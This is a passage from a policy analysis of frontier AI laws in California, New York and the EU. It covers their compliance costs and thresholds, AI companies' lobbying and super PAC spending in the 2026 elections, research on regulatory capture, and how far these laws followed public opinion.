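The European Act places more requirements on more companies. Every developer of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also prepare technical documents for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. A developer whose model passes the computation threshold must notify the Commission. It can argue that the model isn't dangerous enough for the extra safety duties, but being small doesn't exempt it. The Act sends more information to regulators than to the public, whereas California requires developers to publish the reports on their websites (DWT, 2025).

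### What the thresholds are worth

Suppose the full set of duties costs $5 million a year, enough for about ten specialists and some outside advice, and the basic duties cost $500,000. The table shows these costs as a share of revenue for three imaginary developers that have each trained a model above the threshold.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Full duties for everyone | Full duties only above $500 million |
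|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $50 million | 10% | 1% |
| Middle-sized | $600 million | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Very large | $30 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The revenue threshold removes nine-tenths of the small developer's burden but none of the middle-sized developer's, which is about 50 times that of the very large one. This resembles the pattern among American companies generally, although Trebbi and colleagues measured size by employees, and AI companies can earn a lot of revenue with few staff.

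These costs are small compared with the cost of computation. Training on 100,000 chips for a month, enough for 10²⁶ operations, costs about $140 million, assuming each chip costs $2 an hour. The basic duties would add 0.4% to this and the full duties 3.6%.

The claim that regulation protects incumbents is more plausible for the European law than for the American ones. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, would cost about $14 million on the same assumptions, and full duties at $5 million a year would add more than a third. European duties probably also cost more than California's, because companies must test for risks and reduce them as well as describe how they do so. The maximum fine would be €15 million for the small developer, about a third of its annual revenue, but only 3% of annual revenue for the very large one, although regulators don't have to impose the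 maximum.

Crossing the revenue threshold would add $4.5 million in annual costs, which might tempt a company with stable revenue to stay just below it. But for a developer that doubles its revenue every year, the extra cost would be less than 1% of the revenue it added that year.

New York's charge for the regulator's costs could slightly worsen the middle-sized developer's position. The law divides these costs "pro rata" but gives no formula. If ten developers each paid a tenth of a $10 million budget, the charge would be 0.17% of revenue for the middle-sized developer and 0.003% for the very large one. Charging in proportion to revenue would avoid this difference.

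### How good the cost estimates are

The $5 million is only an assumption, and the texts of the two state laws contain no estimate of developers' costs. Official estimates of compliance costs seem reasonable on average. When Trebbi and colleagues converted their figures into working hours, the total came to between 49% and 121% of what federal agencies had estimated for their own rules. The estimate for any single rule could still be inaccurate.

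Estimates for the EU AI Act have varied much more. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that a small company with one such system might pay up to €400,000. It put the Act's total cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years.

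Much of the gap between the two estimates came from different assumptions about how many systems would count as high-risk, and about whether a company already had quality-management procedures or would have to create them. Neither estimate was about frontier models, but the cost of complying with frontier AI laws also depends on what procedures a developer already has. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. If compliance costs $5 million and a large developer was already spending $4 million of that, the law costs it only another $1 million, while a rival without a framework pays the full $5 million when it reaches the revenue threshold.

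That can look like protection for incumbents, and sometimes it will be. But without the law, the rival would have had an advantage from doing less safety work. Removing that advantage is one reason for the law, and it also protects careful newcomers from careless incumbents.

### When the thresholds go out of date

Ball's objection that fixed thresholds become outdated is right about computation. If the price of computation halved every two years, the $140 million training run would cost about $4 million after ten years. A small company could then count as a "frontier developer" without being near the frontier. The revenue threshold would still exempt it from most of the duties, but inflation lowers that threshold in real terms. After ten years of 3% inflation, $500 million would be worth about $370 million in today's money.

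California has partly prepared for this. From January 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the definitions. It has to consider whether a developer could tell in advance that the law applied to it and whether outsiders could check this. These aims are sensible, but they favour simple numbers, which go out of date fastest. The legislature would have to pass each change, whereas in Europe the Commission can adjust the computation threshold without a new law.

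A threshold can also become too high. As training methods improve, models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may become as capable as today's frontier models. In the California law, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be needed. Today's exemption for small developers may therefore not last, and an investor with a ten-year horizon might reasonably consider that.

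### Users and open-weight developers

Customers may pay for regulation even if the law doesn't apply to them, but on the figures above, the amount would be tiny. The very large developer could recover its whole cost by charging an extra 2 cents on every $100 of sales. The middle-sized one would need 83 cents, and would probably have to absorb most of it because its larger competitor has no reason to raise prices by so much.

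What happened to websites after the GDPR suggests a more serious risk. A hospital or bank might decide that a developer with a published safety framework is the safer choice, and avoid a small developer that the law doesn't require to publish one. The small developer would then save money under the exemption but lose customers. It could publish a framework voluntarily, but then it would have to pay the cost that the exemption was supposed to spare it.

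Open-weight developers let anyone download a model's weights and run or modify the model, which makes them the kind of competitor that Stigler's theory expects incumbents to resist. Neither state law bans open release or gives it special treatment. Releasing the weights counts as deploying the model, so the developer must publish the same report as other developers. The duty to secure weights covers only unreleased ones. A company that gives its model away may have too little revenue to count as a large developer, unless it has a rich parent company.

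Most people who modify an open model also seem to fall outside the state laws. Fine-tuning counts towards the 10²⁶ operations, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", so a start-up that adds a small amount of training to someone else's very large model should not qualify as one. No court has yet confirmed this reading. The European Commission's guidelines give a clearer rule of thumb, under which someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

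European law exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties, but not the most powerful ones. Developers of open models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must assess and reduce risks just as developers of closed models do. This is harder for them because they can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded and usually can't see how people use it. A strict duty to prevent misuse could make open release impractical even if no law mentioned open release. Such a duty would help companies that sell access to closed models, whether or not the danger justified it.

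### Permission instead of disclosure

Unlike disclosure rules, licences make new companies wait for permission, and drug approval gives some idea of which companies wait longest. Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues studied 1,080 new drugs submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1950 and 2006 and later approved.

The first drugs for a disease were approved faster than later ones. Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, ranked drugs by their order of entry into each market. Drugs one standard deviation later in that order on a logarithmic scale, a typical difference between drugs, tended to wait about 3.6 months longer for approval.

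Differences between diseases accounted for much of the pattern and differences between companies did not, which is evidence against regulatory capture. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that the FDA was probably responding to patients. People with an untreatable disease press hard for the first drug, and the pressure eases once they have one. The researchers' model predicts this advantage for early drugs even when the later ones are better.

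An AI licensing office might behave the same way. Schools and hospitals would press it to approve the first model that did something they badly needed, but few would campaign for the fifth. The established developer would gain from the delay without lobbying for it. For the newcomer imagined earlier, with $1 billion of investors' money, a wait of 3.6 months would cost about $30 million, six times the assumed annual cost of full disclosure duties. The delay could be longer or shorter for AI, since the FDA often waits for evidence from human trials. Because AI models become outdated within months, the newcomer could also lose most of its potential sales while it waited.

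Compulsory audits would probably have an effect between those of disclosure and licensing. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law doesn't require them. If audits added $10 million a year for each large developer, the total burden would rise to 2.5% of revenue for the middle-sized developer and 0.05% for the very large one. If a developer could not release a model until one of a few busy auditors had examined it, the delay would matter more than the money.

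New York's filing requirement is a bit like a licence, because operating without a current statement is illegal. But the office doesn't judge whether a model is safe before the developer releases it. A future legislature could add that power fairly easily, since the office and the filing system will already exist.

### What is too early to measure

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the RAISE Act won't apply until January 2027. California's first annual report on safety incidents is due by then, but it will contain only anonymous totals and doesn't have to cover costs or competition. Brookings describes SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later regulation, but the evidence collected under it is mostly about danger.

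More time may not settle the question. Johnson and colleagues could compare thousands of websites, but there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers. If one of them fails in 2028, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was regulation, a bad model or the price of chips. A national law could also preempt the state laws before they have had much effect.

Enforcement is also uncertain. A developer may spend far less than $5 million if it expects no inspections, or far more if it fears a hostile attorney general. The GDPR's effect on most website suppliers faded during a period without fines, so the first years of an AI law could also be a misleading guide to its effects.

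Researchers could learn more from how companies behave near the thresholds. If several developers reported training runs just below 10²⁵ operations in Europe or 10²⁶ in the United States, that would suggest they found the duties expensive enough to avoid. Researchers could also check whether small developers withhold new models from Europe more often than large ones do. A company might have other reasons for either decision, such as a shortage of chips or a dispute over copyright, but a pattern across several companies would be hard to dismiss.

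## How AI companies try to influence the rules

AI companies leave records of their efforts to shape AI laws. In the United States, they must report their spending on federal lobbying every quarter, and political committees must report most of the money they raise and spend on elections. These records show fairly well who paid whom, but much less about what a company asked for or whether it got it.

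### Lobbying in Washington

Meta spends more on federal lobbying than any other big technology company. It spent $26.3 million in 2025, according to figures from the campaign group Issue One cited in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Anthropic spent $3.1 million that year and OpenAI nearly $3 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

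The table gives quarterly spending in millions of dollars. The figures come from Axios (2025) and two 2026 Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*.

| Quarter | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 8.0 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| January–March 2026 | 7.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| April–June 2026 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

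Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, according to the Axios article *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Its total for the first nine months of the year was about $19.0 million, slightly less than the $19.6 million it spent in the same period of 2025. Spending is growing at the specialised AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the same quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a government watchdog. POGO evidently counts more filings than Axios does, so its growth rate is more useful here than its total.

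Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together paid for 324 lobbyists between April and June 2026, about three for every five members of Congress, according to the watchdog Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Public Citizen, another watchdog, counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists, in its report *Generative Influence*.

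Not all of these people work for the AI industry. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect musicians' copyright from AI developers, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. A society of composers and music publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Ball's prediction that threatened professions would press for their own AI rules seems to be coming true, at least in music. Bloomberg Government put lobbying firms' income from AI-related work in 2025 at almost $130 million, but clients don't have to disclose how much of a fee was for AI rather than other issues, such as taxes.

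The filings also list the subjects of lobbying but not the client's position on them. In early 2026 Anthropic lobbied on "acceptable use policy" and supply chain risk, both clearly related to its dispute with the Department of Defense. In the next quarter it lobbied on AI safety standards. A company that lobbies on a safety standard might want it stricter, weaker or just closer to what the company already does.

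### People who move between companies and government

Companies often hire lobbyists who used to work for the officials the companies now need to persuade. Anthropic's first in-house lobbyist had been a lawyer in Biden's Justice Department and for Democrats on the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbying spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Another of its lobbyists had been a senior Republican aide on the judiciary committee. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reported that several technology companies hired people close to the Trump administration in 2025. In France, the former digital minister Cédric O became a shareholder and adviser at Mistral, the country's leading AI developer.

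People also move from industry into government. David Sacks was a venture capitalist before he became Trump's adviser on AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI while keeping their jobs.

Moves between government and AI companies can make government more competent. An agency that refused to hire anyone from a frontier developer would have trouble finding people who had trained a frontier model. But officials who expect to work in the industry later may avoid offending it, and an adviser who still runs a company has an obvious conflict of interest. A list of people who have made these moves isn't enough to distinguish between these effects. Comparing the decisions of officials who later joined AI companies with those of similar officials who didn't would be more informative, but there are too few cases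 so far.

### Leading the Future and Public First

The industry's election spending was new in 2026, and most of it went through super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. By April 2026, the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*). It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its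 supporters argue that 50 sets of rules would slow American developers and give China an advantage (The Next Web, 2026).

A rival network, Public First, started a few months later and wants stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, the former congressman who criticised the House preemption draft, helps run it. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to opponents of regulation (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

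Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that the group not spend it on elections. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for public education and spend more of its other money on candidates. The nonprofit does not publish its donors. As of May, nobody had disclosed who funded the network's super PAC advertising, according to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*.

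Spending by the super PAC Leading the Future has also been hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the group sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

The networks' policy positions are closer than their competing ads suggest. Both support some guardrails, including protection for children online, according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. They differ most over preemption, but Anthropic's stated objection is to freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", so it might accept a strict enough national law that overrode the states' own.

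Smaller groups joined in. Meta promised tens of millions of dollars to two super PACs of its own, Issue One reported, and a group called Innovation Council Action pledged about $100 million to oppose regulation. AI super PACs actually spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats during the whole campaign, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White, whose figures Stan uses. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than twice that amount, $180 million, in gifts from AI companies and their backers.

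### The fight over Alex Bores

Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, in which voters choose a party's candidate. Of that, $21.3 million concerned Alex Bores, a member of New York's state legislature who had co-written the RAISE Act. Bores was running for Congress in a Manhattan district where the winner of the Democratic primary was almost certain to win the seat.

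Stan's figures are a little higher, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million to support him. In June, Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future won only in the sense that Bores lost. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. The $8 million spent attacking Bores did not necessarily decide the race, since nearly twice as much AI money supported him. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

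Leading the Future may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about Bores. White pointed out in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one new member of Congress would have had little effect on AI law, but the attacks could warn other candidates not to support strict rules. Election results wouldn't show whether this worked, because the effect would be bills that legislators decided not to write, which are very hard to count. The warning was also ambiguous, because candidates who watched the race learned that backing AI safety could attract $15 million in support as well as $8 million in attacks.

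### How the candidates fared

In the primaries, crypto and AI super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of the 88 seats where they had spent money, according to White's election-night count in *Election results*. But super PACs can raise their success rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning can expect 38 victories even if its advertising changes no votes.

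Close races are more informative, and the groups did badly in them. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the side supported by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the twelve competitive general election races with a known result by the next morning. These totals mostly reflect crypto groups, which spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone. The table therefore includes only the races in White's account that involved AI groups, and only those groups' money. In some races, they spent that money in the primary.

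| Race | AI group and the side it took | Amount | Did that side win in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for the Republican | $4.1 million | No |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for the Republican | $1.0 million | No |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, for the Republican | $960,000 | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for the Republican | $810,000 | No |
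| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, against the Republican | $612,000 | Yes |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, for the Republican | $509,000 | No |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, against the Republican | $600,000 | Yes |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for the Republican | $263,000 | Yes |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for the Republican | $171,000 | No |
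| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for the Republican | $81,000 | No |

(Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation. Stan gives $4.8 million for South Carolina.)

Republicans lost eight of these nine races in a year when Democrats took both chambers of Congress. Knowing only whether a group had supported or opposed the Republican would have been enough to predict nine of the ten results in the last column. Public First did better than Leading the Future, but mainly because it opposed a Republican in Colorado and supported one in Nebraska who won. The table gives almost no evidence about whether voters preferred strict or light AI rules.

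AI money may have hurt some of the candidates it was meant to help. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent Darline Graham "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres helped shape several important races. But nobody can know how Graham would have done without the $4 million in AI money.

Leading the Future seems to have noticed the risk. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that in July the group still had $31 million ready for the general election. It spent only about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million. In late October, Sledge found that contested general election races had received only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly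 not working.

Many of the advertisements did not mention AI regulation. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", and another called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Both came from arms of Leading the Future. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the group spent about $372,000 airing a similar television advertisement for Gober, which mentioned only technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won his primary, but his voters had not endorsed the group's AI policy, which most of them probably didn't know existed.

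Winning candidates still know who paid for the advertising. If this spending has any effect, it is more likely to gain legislators' attention after the election than voters' support before it. The best evidence would be how these legislators vote in 2027.

### What researchers have found

Donations are only one way for a company to influence policy, and experts interviewed before the super PACs existed were more worried about others. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, compiled a list of 15 mechanisms of influence and interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about AI policy in the United States. The mechanisms that came up most often were

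| Mechanism | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems, standards and measurements policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, meetings and testimony | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting research that then influences policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Choosing what to share with government and what to withhold | 9 |

AI companies can set the agenda without giving anyone money. Suppose a legislature wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities, and the only mature tests are ones the developers wrote. Officials will probably adopt these tests and may never discuss a danger the tests leave out. This can happen even if the developers wrote the tests in good faith.

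Most of the experts' fears were about missing or weak AI regulation, or regulation that emphasized some goals too much at the expense of others. These fears are closer to Carpenter's corrosive capture than to Stigler's theory, which Wei and colleagues say is what most commentators on AI mean by "capture". But the interviews show only what informed outsiders believe. Seventeen people are too few for the difference between 15 and 13 to mean much, and many experts may mention a mechanism simply because it is easy to see.

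*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of influence in five categories. It counts 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common categories were influencing how people talk and think about AI, and evading laws on subjects such as copyright and privacy or interpreting them in disputed ways. The argument that most often accompanied the mechanisms was that regulation stifles innovation.

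Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but their method can't show that it is one, and they say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. They also use the word more broadly than Wei and colleagues do. It covers a developer training a model on pirated books, which may be illegal but doesn't in itself influence a policymaker. Their count relies on newspapers, which report what is public and dramatic, so it would miss a quiet meeting that changed a bill.

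Federal agencies that are considering a rule usually invite written comments from the public. Companies could use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. The most direct test of this is in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, for which Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, then used a language model to find the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

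Businesses cited less evidence than most other organisations. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one from a university or civil society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work, but when they did, that work was more often not yet peer-reviewed.

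Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. That seems right, but citations are an imperfect measure of influence. OpenAI can tell an agency what its own models can do without citing any evidence, and the agency may have no way to check. The study also didn't track what the agencies decided. Companies that rely on private meetings have little reason to put much effort into public comments, so the result could even mean that they influence regulators in other ways.

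### Accusations of capture

In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story of the bootleggers and Baptists to AI, as the R Street Institute also did. In his version, the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from barriers to new competitors.

In October 2025, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears of AI, Sacks wrote that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some members of Congress have since made similar accusations, and quotes the researcher and former diplomat James Andrew Lewis, who said that companies benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors".

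Amodei replied to Sacks in a blog post, stressing how much Anthropic had cooperated with the Trump administration. He also argued that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, could hardly harm start-ups because it was written to spare companies with less than $500 million in revenue. This answers the charge about start-ups well, but is less convincing against the charge that Anthropic might gain an advantage over middle-sized rivals. That advantage would be small, though, since the costs estimated earlier are about 0.8% of revenue for a company just above the threshold.

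Those who accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture also have interests at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies that would have to follow the rules, and it raised its spending on outside lobbyists by more than 220% in 2025, to $1 million. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors who complain about capture when the complaint serves them, and cite Andreessen as an example. A company that wants no regulation can benefit from telling people that regulation is a plot by its competitors, especially where many voters already distrust both government and big business.

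Some supporters of regulation overstate how one-sided the spending is. Anthropic has spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in 2026, and Public First spent more on Bores than Leading the Future spent against him. Yet Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability."

Self-interest doesn't show that either Andreessen or Amodei is wrong. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI safety in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed, so he did not invent the worry to protect the company.

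### What the companies supported

A company's response to actual proposals is better evidence than its rivals' claims about it. Stigler's theory predicts that large developers will favour costly rules, whereas corrosive capture would mean that they weaken or prevent such rules.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024: safety duties and liability for the most expensive models | Opposed | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour | Opposed | Opposed |
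| National moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | In favour | Opposed | In favour | In favour |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused |

OpenAI's call for licences in 2023 is the best evidence for Stigler's theory. But at the time, the company was also lobbying in Europe to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category. When California considered SB 53, OpenAI asked the governor to treat developers as compliant if they already followed similar federal or European rules, while Anthropic endorsed the bill.

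Apart from Anthropic, the large American developers have mostly opposed binding rules or asked for lighter ones. Stigler's theory doesn't explain this well. Their opposition would make more sense if they expected regulation to burden them more than their future rivals, which is plausible because the thresholds in these laws exempt most of those rivals. The pattern fits corrosive capture better, though it also fits an honest belief that the bills were bad or that 50 different sets of rules would be unworkable. One way to distinguish these explanations is to see whether a company that objects to a patchwork of state laws will support a *strict* national one.

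The European code is a less useful test because signing it, though voluntary, mostly gives a developer a clearer way to show that it complies with a law it must follow anyway. Meta had more reason than the others to object, because it had released the weights of its main models, and misuse is harder to control after such a release.

Anthropic's record fits at least two explanations. The company may believe what it says about the danger. Or it may want rules that force its competitors to spend as much on safety as it does, while adding little to its own costs because it already does most of what they require. That motive would be self-interested, but it wouldn't make the rules bad for the public. A harder test would be whether Anthropic supported a rule that burdened it more than its rivals, such as a compulsory delay for the developer with the most capable model at a time when that was Anthropic.

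### Why spending and access do not prove capture

Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, claims that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". But companies spend most when they are in trouble. Anthropic's lobbying spending reached a record in the first quarter of 2026, when the Department of Defense labelled it a supply chain risk, and another in the second, when the Commerce Department restricted its models. This spending is better read as a sign of the threats Anthropic faced than of its power in Washington.

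High spending doesn't show that companies expect to succeed, either. Suppose a rule would cost a developer $10 billion over several years. A campaign that costs $20 million is worth paying for if it lowers the chance of the rule by more than

*20 million / 10 billion = 0.2 percentage points*

OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, so both can afford many campaigns that will probably fail. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, although some of the largest lobbying operations in the country supported it.

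Access to officials is also hard to interpret. When Zuckerberg joins a White House council, Meta may gain influence over policy, or the administration may have already agreed with Meta and wanted its support. Either way, officials will learn something from people who build AI systems. For this reason, Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, and they count influence as regulatory capture only if it produces a policy against the public interest.

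Better evidence would trace a particular clause from a company's request to the final text. Issue One comes close by claiming that Meta worked behind the scenes to add legal immunity for the industry to a Senate bill on children's online safety. Drafts and messages from the negotiations could confirm who asked for the clause, what they asked for and who resisted. Unless the clause became law, though, they would prove only that Meta had tried to influence the legislation.

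## Whether decisions on AI have followed public opinion

Lobbying matters most when it leads officials to decide against what most people want. Political scientists look for this by measuring congruence, which is how often policy agrees with majority opinion, and responsiveness, which is whether a policy becomes more likely to pass as more people support it. Policy can be congruent without being responsive, because officials may happen to want what voters want.

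### Does American policy follow opinion?

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known study of whether US policy follows public opinion. They examined 1,779 proposed national policies that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each policy they estimated support at different income levels, recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the policy within four years. They concluded that affluent citizens and organised business had considerable influence, while average citizens had almost none.

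But the affluent and the middle class usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of these policies, or 89.6%. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle class 87 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The affluent did have an advantage in getting new policies adopted. The government adopted 37% of the policies that only the affluent favoured, compared with 26% of those that only the middle class favoured.

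In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns argued that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that this is not enough, since a middle class that gets its way only because richer people agree with it has little protection when they stop agreeing.

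Gilens had also tried to separate the groups by looking only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this method can give misleading results.

| Kind of policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
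| More popular with the affluent | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| More popular with the affluent | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| More popular with the poor | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| More popular with the poor | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Within each kind of policy, a policy with 20 points more support among the poor has a 10-point higher chance of adoption. But if we combine all four rows, policies with 30%, 50% and 70% support among the poor all have an average chance of 35%, so the poor seem to have no influence. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

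The paradox doesn't prove that officials listened to the poor. The table would look the same if officials had followed only the affluent, or if they had given both groups equal weight and something else, such as business lobbying, had helped the policies that the affluent liked more. Enns concludes that the real data also can't show which income group officials followed. When he instead compared the whole public with interest groups, public opinion and the positions of business groups predicted what the government did about equally well.

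The "affluent" in these studies are at the 90th percentile of family income, which was about $155,000 in 2022, or roughly what two teachers in California might earn together. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), Enns and the statistician Andrew Gelman agree that the surveys can't measure the influence of the very rich. That influence matters most here, since Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman are far above the 90th percentile.

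Policy often differs from majority opinion on other subjects too. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with the majority 66% of the time, and cited earlier research in which policies matched majority opinion only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. So a few AI decisions that went against public opinion would not be strong evidence that AI companies have unusual power.

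### California's veto and second attempt

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers that failed to comply.

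Polls on the bill gave very different results. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 59% of Californians in support in July and 70% in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in support and 46% against, after telling respondents that small start-ups might be fined tens of millions of dollars. Few respondents can have known the bill well, so most were reacting to the pollster's description. Less slanted polls found a general preference for regulation, which suggests that a majority probably leaned in favour of the bill, though not firmly.

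Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people a "false sense of security" when smaller models might be just as dangerous. But a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computation threshold and applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Since SB 53 is even narrower, narrow coverage was probably not his main reason for the veto.

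SB 53 demands less of developers than the bill Newsom vetoed. It is a disclosure law, with no general duty of care and no compulsory audits. Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice after the veto, and their June 2025 report emphasised transparency and evidence. SB 53 is consistent with that advice and with what most developers could accept. It only partly follows public opinion, because people support independent review of powerful models as strongly as they support publication of safety tests.

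### New York's rewritten law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original text prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewrite removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Neither change was needed to let developers use much of the same paperwork in both states, which is a decent argument for making two large states' laws similar. Legislators could have kept the ban and still matched California's definitions, and lower fines do not reduce paperwork.

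The change also moved New York away from what people told pollsters they wanted. Most people in the national Verasight survey supported letting the government block risky models, but fewer than half supported this strongly. The governor may reasonably have guessed that few voters would notice the difference between the two versions.

### The vote of 99 to 1

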